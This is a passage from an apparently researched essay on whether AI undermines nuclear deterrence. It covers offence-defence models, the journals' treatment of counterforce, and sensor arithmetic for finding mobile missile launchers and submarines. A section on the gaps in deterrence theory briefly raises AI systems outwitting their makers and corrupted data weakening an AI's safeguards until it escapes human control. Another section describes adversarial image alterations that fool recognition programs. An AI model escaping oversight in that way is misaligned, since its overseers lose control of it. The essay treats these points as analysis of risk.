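In the other model, an invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. The attacker loses troops in proportion to the number of defenders it meets, and only a limited number of troops can fight effectively in one place. The table applies both formulas to equal investments, with ten flaws in one model and ten points of attack in the other. In the invasion, a unit is the largest force that fits at one point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it meets.

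| Units invested by each side | Expected zero days | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When each side has one unit, the invader puts all of it at one point and meets a tenth of a unit there. When each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, just enough to stop a full unit. In both columns, higher investment first helps the attacker and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this offensive-then-defensive scaling and reported that it held when they relaxed their assumptions, for instance by letting the defender in the invasion case bring up reinforcements.

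They identified four conditions that together produce the pattern. The defender can hold any point it fully covers, and with enough spending it can cover every point. If the defender spends less than that, the attacker can find gaps, and success at even one point affects the outcome.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If interceptors stop 80 per cent of the missiles they are fired at, two missiles reach a warship when ten interceptors are fired at ten missiles, and twenty reach it when a hundred are fired at a hundred. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Drones that hover and coordinate might be able to do so, though Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this far from certain.

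In this argument, AI increases the amount of searching for software flaws that each side can do. Once a program can find flaws, running more copies costs little, so better tools act like higher spending on both sides. In this model, they help attackers first, but would eventually help defenders if defenders could find most of the flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. However, highly tuned tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender from the start. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect ambiguous.

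The article shows that two researchers from AI governance could publish in an established journal by improving the field's own theory. This approach limited the article's scope. None of the four cases involves a nuclear weapon, and the AI in the models works exactly as its owner wishes. The researchers declined to say whether their results made war more or less likely, because theorists disagree about how an advantage for attackers affects stability. Grauer noticed that they do not seem to define strategic stability, although it is one of their keywords. Acceptance was also easier than for an ordinary submission, because the editors of the special issue had asked for work that drew on theory.

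Influence ran in both directions, because a shared vocabulary let newcomers dispute offence-defence theory as well as borrow it. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that earlier theorists had mostly treated the balance as a fixed property of an era, and suggested that the theory might need substantial revision. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, later challenged the belief that an advantage for attackers always leaves states worse off. In their model, states do best when defence is strong and worst in the middle, where they must carry heavy arms burdens to deter attack. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

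Sceptics used the same vocabulary. Grauer read the special issue as a rebuttal of dire predictions about arms races and sudden wars, and thought the rebuttal was useful because it was grounded in established theory. By 2019 the journals had accepted AI and nuclear stability as a subject worth studying, which is weaker than accepting that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

### Reputation, money and official demand

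Another of several possible explanations is that editors trusted authors they already knew for nuclear work. This fits Lieber and Press, Long and Green, and Bracken. It also fits two of the special issue's three editors, Todd Sechser, who had co-written a book on nuclear coercion, and Caitlin Talmadge, who had written on whether China would use nuclear weapons in a conventional war. It fits Garfinkel and Dafoe poorly, and it fits Leys, who was still a law student, even less well.

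Foundations and government programmes paid for some of the research. Lieber and Press developed their 2017 article into a chapter of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. In the book's acknowledgements, they thank the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, and they thank their universities for research grants. They do not say who funded which chapter, so the list does not show that a funder wanted the counterforce argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe had a grant from the European Research Council, which funds research in every discipline. Grants more readily explain why scholars had time to write on a subject than why a journal accepted the result.

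Defence ministries wanted such work, but the order of publication counts mildly against official demand as the main reason the journals accepted it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a December 2019 essay for policy readers, began with the official interest in AI, which the US National Security Strategy had listed among a few technologies critical to the country's future. Officials also had ties to the scholars. Neil Narang, the third editor of the special issue, had been an adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2015 and 2016, and Talmadge had been a consultant to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. But the academic *Journal of Strategic Studies* and *International Security* printed the arguments about exposed arsenals in 2014 and 2017, before the Air Force's own journal printed Leys in 2018. A ministry keen on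 AI would also have welcomed articles on how to win with it as much as warnings about it.

The last explanation is that an editor could accept the claims without believing any bold forecast about technology. Geist and Lohn argued that a state might feel much less secure "even if AI only modestly improves" an enemy's ability to combine data on that state's missiles. They thought that gradually refining existing techniques might be enough for image analysis and target recognition.

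Bahcecik found similar caution in the articles he reviewed, a selection of his own that he did not treat as a systematic sample. The writers agreed that AI would change warfare, distrusted "futuristic" and "alarmist" talk, and often discussed only narrow AI, meaning programs built for limited tasks. He added that some used the distinction between narrow and general AI to brand critics as alarmists and present their own view as "saner". Their modesty was therefore partly a way of claiming authority. It also overlaps with the main explanation, because deterrence theory can accommodate modest claims about sensors.

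Separating these causes would require the referees' reports and the rejected manuscripts. If familiar theory mattered most, unknown authors who used it should have fared better than famous ones who did not. If reputation mattered most, the reverse should hold. Leys is a published example of an unknown author who used familiar theory, and Payne comes close to being a famous one who did not. Nobody knows how many of each the journals rejected. Acknowledgements could show whether the same few funders recur and whether their grants came before each cluster of articles. Comparing AI with other technologies would also help. The special issue discussed 3D printing and hypersonic missiles in the same terms as AI, so AI probably received no special favour.

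One surviving account of peer criticism concerns a book rather than a journal article. Lieber and Press recalled a day-long workshop at the University of Chicago where colleagues criticised every chapter of their manuscript. They had framed the book narrowly, but their colleagues slowly persuaded them that it was really a critique of the theory of the nuclear revolution. The workshop thus led them to connect a technical argument to the field's central theory, and it is reasonable to suppose that referees had the same effect on some articles. On this evidence, the fit with theory best explains the form the claims took, while grants and official interest probably explain why so many people were writing about the subject.

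### Ideas that theory could not absorb

The RAND workshops of 2017 discussed superintelligence, an idea that did not fit deterrence theory. Geist and Lohn set out the case for it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that a machine able to improve itself might far surpass people within hours or minutes. They set the case aside because a benevolent machine would save humanity from nuclear war, while a hostile one would have many ways to cause extinction besides nuclear strikes. The participants disagreed sharply. Complacents thought superintelligence unlikely, and probably safer than human beings if it came. Alarmists thought it inevitable in the end and likely to destroy humanity. Subversionists expected it to resist both an enemy's tricks and its owner's control. Deterrence theory explains how rivals who can hurt each other behave, so it did not apply to a world in which only one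 power mattered. That is a good reason for nuclear planners to leave the subject alone, but it does not settle how likely such a machine is.

This habit of working with existing concepts goes beyond the nuclear articles. In 2024, Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, reviewed research on AI in her field in *AI Technologies and International Relations*. She sorted it into work on the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. She found that scholars of strategy mostly add AI to analyses based on established ideas and see no pressing need for new ones. They tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends or as a force with its own logic to which states can only adapt. She also found sceptics among them, many of them scholars of military innovation, who doubt that AI is as revolutionary as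 others claim.

The finding is more striking because, as Bode notes, academic publishing encourages scholars to propose new concepts. Writers on strategy and AI either resisted that incentive or had a stronger one to stay with theory their readers knew. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton partly defended this reliance on familiar theory. He called realism, which explains world politics by states' competition for security, a useful starting point. He also asked whether anyone could study AI without the security dilemma, Jervis's idea that a state arming for its own safety makes others less safe.

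Bode's references also include *Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne, which the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published in 2016, a year before Altmann and Sauer's article in *Survival* and four years before Johnson's articles. She cites it for the competition between states over AI, so it does not change when nuclear vulnerability entered the journals. It does show that one of them had published an article on AI by name earlier than the nuclear literature suggests.

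Translation helped by turning a vague fear into answerable questions, such as how long a warhead takes to reach a moving launcher. It gave critics sixty years of objections to draw on, and it connected AI with remedies that governments understood, such as keeping certain weapons away from a rival's borders. But it also carried over the older theory's weaknesses. Grauer complained that models of the offence-defence balance and deterrence assume rational leaders with perfect information and neglect politics and human failings.

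Other risks were left out because the theory has no terms for them. Deterrence theorists ask what one government will do to another, and they treat a weapon as something its owner controls unless it breaks or a subordinate misuses it. That view doesn't easily account for an accident caused by an AI system that has learned to do something its makers did not intend. Perrow's theory comes closer, but the accidents it describes require many interacting parts, whereas a single trained program can go wrong while every component works as designed.

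In an essay that cites events of 2025, a writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, judged nuclear deterrence theory the richest in strategic studies and recommended it to anyone thinking about AI and stability. But the writer also found gaps in the theory, because nuclear weapons have no equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of ensuring that an AI system's aims and actions stay compatible with its owner's. Nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

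The state isolated the Manhattan Project's scientists, but private companies lead the development of AI, and some release their models for anyone to use. Aircraft found evidence of the Soviet Union's first bomb test in 1949 by collecting fallout on paper filters. The West Point essayist expected that no comparable evidence would reveal a rival's superintelligence.

The old theory may even be wrong about the effect of deception. Geist and Lohn's Subversionists thought that fooling an enemy's tracker could be stabilising. The essayist raised the possibility that a steady flow of corrupted data could also damage an advanced AI system's safeguards, so that a trick meant to protect a deterrent contributed to the system escaping human control. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but a theory of two governments hiding and seeking weapons would leave out the risk.

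Scholars elsewhere in international relations have tried to supply the missing terms. Toni Erskine argues that researchers must analyse AI systems as a new, synthetic kind of agent to explain world politics. The British International Studies Association has published a summary of her article, which she wrote for the fiftieth anniversary issue of the *Review of International Studies*. The *Review* covers all of international relations, and her argument starts from what AI systems are, which an author writing about counterforce could avoid discussing.

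## Can AI find and target mobile missiles?

Better pattern recognition ought to matter most for mobile missiles, which survive by staying hidden. The journals' case that this protection is failing rests mainly on two articles, neither of them about AI: one by Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors, and one by Long and Green on American efforts to track Soviet launchers. What AI adds is easier to see by following an attack from the first radar image to the last warhead, since a failure at any step leaves missiles that can strike back.

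### Accuracy against hardening, sensors against concealment

Lieber and Press (2017) argued that advances in computing had made hardening largely ineffective and were eroding concealment, and that arms cuts since the Cold War had weakened the protection that large numbers give.

Their firmest numbers are for accuracy. They estimated the chance that one American warhead would destroy a silo that could withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of pressure. For a warhead on a land-based missile, the chance rose from about 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent in 2017. For the best submarine-launched warhead, it rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent. By 2017, most of the remaining failures came from missiles breaking down, and few from warheads missing.

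Fewer misses also eased an old problem for attackers, that dust from one warhead can destroy those that follow. A warhead that misses its silo and explodes near the ground throws up debris, which forms a dust cloud within six to eight seconds and takes about twenty minutes to settle. Planners therefore gained little by aiming more than two warheads at one silo. A missile that breaks down on the way leaves no dust over the target, so an attacker whose warheads seldom miss can add a third warhead or quickly assign the target to another missile.

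Lieber and Press applied this model to 200 silos and 100 shelters for mobile launchers. In 1985, two land-based warheads per target would have left 42 silos and 8 shelters intact. None would survive in the model if the attacker used the most powerful submarine warhead, its missiles worked nine times in ten, and it quickly replaced those that failed. Most countries keep their mobile missiles in shelters in peacetime, and a launcher that has not left its base is about as exposed as a silo.

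Accuracy could also make a strike less deadly to civilians. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the distance by which it misses allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful. The weaker warhead can explode high enough to avoid drawing up much debris, which causes heavy fallout. Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five imaginary sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula, while twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air killed about as many as a conventional operation would. They warned against trusting the precise figures, but a leader who expected the smaller toll would have one less reason to hold back.

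The argument about concealment is less exact. There are now more sensors, and they detect more kinds of signal, observe for longer and send their data almost immediately. The first American reconnaissance satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across, and their film could take weeks to reach an analyst. Commercial satellites had a resolution of one foot by 2017.

Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of them various sensors could observe. They first considered satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud and uses the satellite's movement to imitate a much larger antenna. If the United States and its allies shared their satellites, a launcher crew might have only 24 minutes between passes. Four large drones circling 80 kilometres outside the country could watch 54 per cent of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the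 country could move into position to view 84 per cent within five minutes, and the two groups together could cover 97 per cent.

These percentages describe roads within view, which is a long way from launchers found. The model does not include the chance that an analyst or a program would recognise a launcher among other lorries, and the stealthy drones need another sensor to direct them to a suspect vehicle. In a review for the scholarly forum H-Diplo, Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought that readers could come away with an exaggerated impression of how vulnerable launchers are. He pointed to a footnote in which Lieber and Press concede that the North Korean results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. He nonetheless agreed that the trend was against the defender. *International Security* also printed an exchange between the authors and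 two critics, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*

Lieber and Press expected states to respond with jammers, decoys and attacks on satellites, but thought the states hunting the missiles would usually stay ahead. Those states tend to be richer. A defender must also counter many sensors at once, and a precaution often creates a new weakness. For example, launchers that avoid coastal roads crowd into a smaller area inland, and extra guards around a site may reveal that it is important.

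The 2017 article mentions AI only once or twice, in lists of things that computing has improved. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an *International Security* policy brief by the same authors that year, lists AI among several advances that add to the effect of accuracy and sensing. None of the silo calculations depends on AI. Press (2023) gave it more weight in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, writing that AI was already helping to sort raw intelligence and pick out concealed and moving targets.

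In their published summary, Lieber and Press advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They are more cautious in the article itself, where they allow that such weapons could tempt leaders to attack and set off arms races, and that whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on how threatening a country's surroundings are. The most contestable step is in the policy brief, where they argue that restraint on nuclear counterforce would gain little because the United States will improve its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, and rivals will arm in response. That holds only if rivals react to sensors and conventional missiles as strongly as they would to weapons built to disarm them.

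### American efforts against Soviet launchers

Long and Green drew their evidence from history instead of models. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, and that July the Reagan administration ordered the armed forces to find a way to attack mobile targets. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes an official history that says the forces had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force, so even meeting the upper figure could still leave a quarter of the launchers.

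The Americans relied heavily on intercepting radio signals from the launcher and its escort vehicles. Analysts could trace a signal to its source if several receivers picked it up, but satellites alone could narrow the location only to an area several kilometres across. A message's content could give an exact position if the crew reported reaching a named site that analysts had located from earlier patrols. The launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads could carry it.

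It is uncertain how well this worked. A Russian officer, relying on Western press reports, wrote that American satellites had located rail-mobile missiles by intercepting coded radio signals. The official history has two pages on the effort against mobile missiles, but censors removed them entirely, so they are evidence that the effort existed but not that it succeeded. The United States also designed a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously from above Soviet territory, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. Long and Green call much of their evidence suggestive and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

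Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and could not confirm a single launcher destroyed. Long and Green answered that nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, that a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, and that a nuclear strike does not need as precise a location. They added that pilots would have taken greater risks against missiles that could reach American cities.

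Iraqi crews also avoided radio by using landlines and couriers. Long and Green doubted that a government would run its nuclear forces this way, because orders would arrive slowly and crews might need authority to fire on their own. They are probably right about peacetime, but in a crisis, a government that feared for its launchers might accept these drawbacks. The danger would then come more from weaker control over the weapons than from their exposure.

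### Five steps to destroying a launcher

An attacker must detect a possible launcher, identify it, track it, pass its position to a weapon and destroy it. Machine learning helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

Detecting mobile missiles has become much cheaper. In their 2024 *Journal of Strategic Studies* review, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran ruled out ordinary cameras because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Using hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once during less than 1 per cent of the year. An attacker trying to find every launcher therefore needs radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fleet of 21 large radar satellites would cost between $33 billion and $46 billion to design and build.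 Even that fleet could have observed fairly fast vehicles at most two-thirds of the time.

A commercial radar satellite now costs between $5 million and $10 million, but its radar can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large satellite's can. Matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, costing $10 billion to $21 billion before launch and operation. A great power could afford that, and SpaceX had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit by April 2024. Machine learning becomes necessary at this scale because no staff of analysts could examine so many images. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research programme that trains algorithms to search satellite pictures for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch.

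Machine learning should help most with identification, where its errors also do the most harm. If 100 launchers are moving among a million other vehicles, a program that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and correctly dismisses 99.9 per cent of the other vehicles will find 99 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven will be real. Fetter and Sankaran give a higher ratio of false alarms, about 100 false targets for each true one at an error rate of only 0.01 per cent, which implies about a million other vehicles for every launcher.

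An attacker can improve these odds by using earlier intelligence to narrow the search. If only the 10,000 vehicles on likely patrol routes need checking, the same program raises only about ten false alarms. Adding a second sensor instead helps even more. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 98 launchers and one other vehicle pass both tests. Lieber and Press's claim that sensors strengthen one another rests on this arithmetic. The calculation fails if one disguise deceives both sensors, and a sensible defender will look for such a disguise.

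A program's estimate of its own reliability may also be wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a single missile from a slanting view, then gave it data from a sensor pointed almost straight down at several missiles. Fetter and Sankaran report that it was right about 25 per cent of the time while indicating a success rate of 90 per cent. That test took place in or before 2021, and image recognition has improved since, so the result is little evidence of how current systems would perform. Wartime training data is still lacking, a problem Geist and Lohn had noted for AI advisers.

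Tracking a launcher means following the right vehicle even when it enters a tunnel, parks under trees or joins a line of similar lorries. Each time the attacker loses it, the search area grows. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 218 square kilometres after 10 minutes, and about 1,960 after 30, by the geometry that Geist and Lohn used. The area is usually smaller in practice because launchers need roads that can bear their weight. A program trained on years of recorded patrols could shrink it further by estimating which road a crew will choose, if crews do not change their habits when war approaches.

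Passing the launcher's position to a missile in flight is harder, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive new information after launch, because it fears an enemy could use the link to interfere with them or even divert a warhead. Press writes that one American nuclear specialist wished enemies would allow such links on their own weapons, because the United States would exploit them immediately. Warheads on ballistic missiles also cannot change course once their carrier has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Commanders can therefore only choose the target as late as possible before launch. A 1988 study found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten American land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes. Software has surely made this faster since, but the warhead still flies to the position chosen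 before launch, even if the launcher has moved.

Ballistic missiles take between 20 and 40 minutes to arrive, so the attacker faces the larger of the two circles. Unless it can update the missile in flight, it must barrage everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes from several to a dozen warheads if the launcher must stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can turn onto others or leave the road. At the rate in Geist and Lohn's RAND estimate, covering 1,960 square kilometres would take more than 70 large warheads. Better recognition helps a barrage only by making the last sighting more recent.

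Small errors at each step add up. If an attacker succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of the five steps, and the failures are independent, the chance of destroying a given launcher is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 per cent. If the success rate at each step is 95 per cent, that chance falls to 77 per cent. Even with 99 per cent success at each step, an attack on 100 launchers would leave five on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be below 1 per cent. The table shows how much that chance depends on the number of launchers.

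| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 400 | 95% | 20 | practically zero |
| 400 | 99% | 4 | 2% |

The calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. But an attacker who had broken the enemy's codes might find nearly all of them, and one fooled by a new disguise might find hardly any. An average of five could therefore combine a chance of total success with a chance of disaster.

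Both sides in this debate can also be right because states have different numbers of launchers. A state with ten has good reason to be afraid. Against a state with hundreds, an attacker could hope only to reduce the retaliation and stop some of the remaining missiles with defences. Long and Green count such partly disarming attacks as counterforce too. In the critical-risk example, these attacks can lower S, the harm an attacker would suffer by striking first, without reducing it to zero.

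### Deception, and what the defender gains

The cheapest way to defeat a search may be to make launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite pictures. A defender who hides launchers among real traffic does not need to build convincing decoys, because the ordinary lorries serve as decoys.

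A defender can also use radio decoys. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce large numbers of false transmissions that an eavesdropper could hardly tell from real ones, and they think deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap. A defender might then keep its radios on and avoid the isolation that Long and Green thought a nuclear power would refuse to accept.

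Image-recognition programs can also misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Pictures altered to fool one program often fool others, and researchers have made them without access to the inner workings of the program they were attacking. A defender could therefore train its own program to find launchers, look for markings that defeat it, and hope they also defeat the enemy's. In 2020 researchers broke 13 proposed protections against such alterations, though no alteration works against every program. Most of this research used digital images. Some researchers have fooled programs by altering real stop signs, but fooling a program that examines satellite radar images of launchers is a different problem.

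In reply to the objection about deception, Press wrote that sceptics point to early algorithms, but that machine learning is essentially a way of finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve with more data on launchers. This is a good answer to poor camouflage, but a weaker one to a missile hidden in a copy of an ordinary lorry, because the image itself would contain little pattern to find. The attacker would have to recognise the launcher from other signs, such as its guards, its fuel tanker or the garrison it came from. Dropping the escort would improve the disguise but make the missile easier to steal. Press also observed that even sceptics concede that the operators of nuclear forces will have less confidence in their weapons' survival.

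A defender can keep its best countermeasures secret until war, so an attacker cannot be sure that software which worked in peacetime will work in an attack. In 1991, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris accidentally confused the software of the American Patriot missile-defence system. Engineers made 11 modifications before the system worked against them. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have no time for such corrections.

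Fetter and Sankaran also consider how the new technologies could help the defender's forces, which Lieber and Press mostly leave out. Thousands of small satellites in low orbit could replace the few large ones that now carry warnings and launch orders, and an enemy would struggle to shoot them all down. With 30,000 satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be well above the horizon from any point on Earth. Small satellites can also help crews navigate when an enemy jams the usual signals. The cameras that threaten launchers also make it harder for a rival to build up its forces in secret, which may prevent exaggerated fears.

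The war in Ukraine offers a limited example, which bears only on communication links because Ukraine has no nuclear launchers. On the eve of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems to try to disrupt Ukraine's military communications, but the Ukrainians still mounted an effective defence. Fetter and Sankaran note that none of the more than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated, and infer that such an attack may work best once, when nobody expects it.

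Their scepticism about machine learning has aged unevenly. They cite a 2020 study's forecast that continued progress in deep learning would be economically unsustainable, yet developers have since built much larger systems. Their points about look-alike vehicles, flight times and the lack of realistic wartime data do not depend on that forecast.

### The state of the question in 2026

The journals still treat this question as open. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on whether small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies will let major powers undermine one another's ability to retaliate.

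Governments' decisions are harder to interpret. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an essay written after the New START treaty expired, describes renewed nuclear expansion by China and Russia and argues that states invest in survivability as arms limits lapse. By the arithmetic in the table, building more launchers is an effective way to counter better tracking. But Press attributes China's shift towards a force that can reliably retaliate to its growing power and ambition. Fetter and Sankaran think that Russia and China are developing long-range hypersonic nuclear weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. Neither explanation requires fear of AI, although planners in both countries may fear it.

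Conventional wars are poor tests of whether a military could find and destroy an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles. Long and Green's objections to using the Scud hunt as a test apply equally to a successful campaign. An air force flying freely over a weak country, against crews who must come out repeatedly to fire, has an easier task than one trying to find every nuclear launcher in Russia in the hour before a war. Destroying half of an enemy's launchers may decide a conventional campaign, but in a nuclear war the remaining half could still fire.

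The Substack writer pimpale makes a newer version of the claim in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, arguing that AI could make a first strike feasible by lowering the cost of large space systems and speeding up military research. On this view, AI matters less for reading images than for making it cheaper to engineer surveillance satellites, missile defences and more accurate weapons. The surveillance part is believable because radar satellites have become cheaper, though this happened through ordinary commercial progress. The rest is a forecast, and a country could also use cheaper engineering to build decoys.

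On the public evidence, AI makes mobile launchers easier to find but does not yet give any state a dependable way to destroy a large force of them once they have dispersed. Small arsenals in small countries are in danger, mostly from the sensors and accuracy that Lieber and Press described, with AI as an aid. Russian and Chinese launchers are most exposed before they leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations for departure could create what looks like a last chance to attack. A program that recognises those preparations does not have to track moving launchers, and the weapons that would use its warning already exist. Signs of a growing threat to launchers already on the move would be nuclear missiles that accept new targets in flight, or accurate weapons stationed a few minutes from the launchers' patrol areas.

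## Can AI make missile submarines findable?

Finding a missile submarine differs from finding a launcher because seawater blocks radar and lets light through only for a short distance. A satellite can watch a submarine in port but loses it soon after it dives, and a nuclear-powered submarine can stay under for months. American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2025). For these reasons strategists usually treat submarines as the most secure retaliatory force.

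If that concealment failed, a state that could track British submarines might be tempted to attack them. Ingram (2016), then head of the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, pointed out that a submarine is slow and that even an indirect underwater explosion can disable it. Attacking one in mid-ocean also carries less risk than attacking Britain itself.

### How navies look for submarines

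Navies hunt submarines mostly by listening, because sound carries far in water. Passive sonar, a set of underwater microphones, picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It gives the direction of the noise but not a reliable distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work that out. The microphones make no sound, so an attack submarine can use them without giving itself away. But modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

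Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it also works against a quiet target. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives the submarine time to leave.

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect shrinks with the cube of distance. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary magnetometers can detect a missile submarine with little residual magnetism from a few hundred metres away. They also consider whether radar satellites could detect a submarine's waves. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine raises no detectable waves.

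Long lines of microphones on the seabed can detect submarines from furthest away, and navies lay them where submarines have to pass. Chinese submarines can reach the Pacific through the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the strait, which estimated that a large American array there would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on conditions and the method of analysis, and a fast one at 50 to 90.

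### What AI and drones could add

AI could recognise submarine noise, merge reports from many sensors, and plan a search by estimating where a submarine is likely to be and revising the estimate each time a search of an area finds nothing.

A program that can recognise signals half as strong as before would extend a sensor's detection range by roughly 40 per cent and double the area it covers, assuming that sound weakens with the square of distance. Conditions at sea can easily outweigh that gain. Stefanick reports that off Hainan, in the South China Sea, a small change of direction can make sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines probably patrol, underwater noise has recently risen about tenfold per decade as shipping has increased. Stefanick doubts that better signal processing will make up for quieter submarines.

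*International Security*, which had published Lieber and Press's article in 2017, published a study with a similar conclusion nine years later. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be evolutionary rather than revolutionary. It judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

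Uncrewed vehicles would give navies more places to listen from. In 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in-water testing of a prototype of Manta Ray, its long-range underwater drone. Fetter and Sankaran think such vehicles could one day help track submarines but note that nobody has proved them in operation.

### The claim of transparent oceans

The idea that drones would expose missile submarines attracted attention in 2016, when Britain was deciding whether to replace the submarines that carry its Trident missiles. In February BASIC published *The Inescapable Net*, in which the technology writer David Hambling wrote that swarms of drones would almost certainly detect missile submarines in the future. In a paper for British Pugwash, a disarmament group founded by scientists, Brixey-Williams (2016) wrote that submarine-hunting drones would have to travel faster than 25 knots,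 operate continuously without docking, largely escape radar, carry extremely sensitive sensors and make intelligent decisions.

Later versions looked further ahead. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study, considered the 2050s, when the next generation of missile submarines will be in service, and warned in its subtitle that avoiding detection might prove impossible. Kajiwara (2020) wrote that AI was about to change the contest between submarines and the forces hunting them. *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, in The Strategist, was more cautious and suggested that digital technology might gradually make detection more reliable.

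Replies came quickly. In the *RUSI Journal* article *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?*, Gates (2016) argued that few of the sensors a drone can carry would detect a deeply submerged submarine, and that those few have a very short range. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw the British government's annual report on the deterrent's vulnerability from 2008 to 2014, answered Hambling in BASIC's *Concerning SSBN Vulnerability*. He recalled that in each of the previous four decades someone had confidently predicted that the oceans would be transparent in the next.

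Altmann and Sauer raised the danger to submarines in *Survival* in 2017, but most of the texts that made the claim at length came from think tanks and universities. Gates, Stefanick and Sanchez examined it in journals, and all three rejected it. Sceptics got at least as much space in the journals as those who raised the alarm.

### How many sensors would it take?

The sceptics' main argument is about scale. A sensor that detects every submarine within 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²), so covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 32,000 sensors. The circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would take about a fifth more sensors. The table ignores this overlap. It also includes the 300 million square kilometres that, by Fetter and Sankaran's figures, American submarines could patrol while staying within range of Russia.

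| Detection radius | Sensors for 10 million sq km | Sensors for 300 million sq km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.2 million | 95 million |
| 5 km | 127,000 | 3.8 million |
| 10 km | 32,000 | 955,000 |
| 50 km | 1,300 | 38,000 |

The answer depends almost entirely on each sensor's detection radius. Gower assumed 1 kilometre, which he called generous against a modern allied submarine, and calculated that covering the North Atlantic and Norwegian Sea alone would take nearly 5 million drones. A radius of 50 kilometres would make the task look manageable, but only a very long seabed array can detect a slow submarine at that distance, and only in good conditions.

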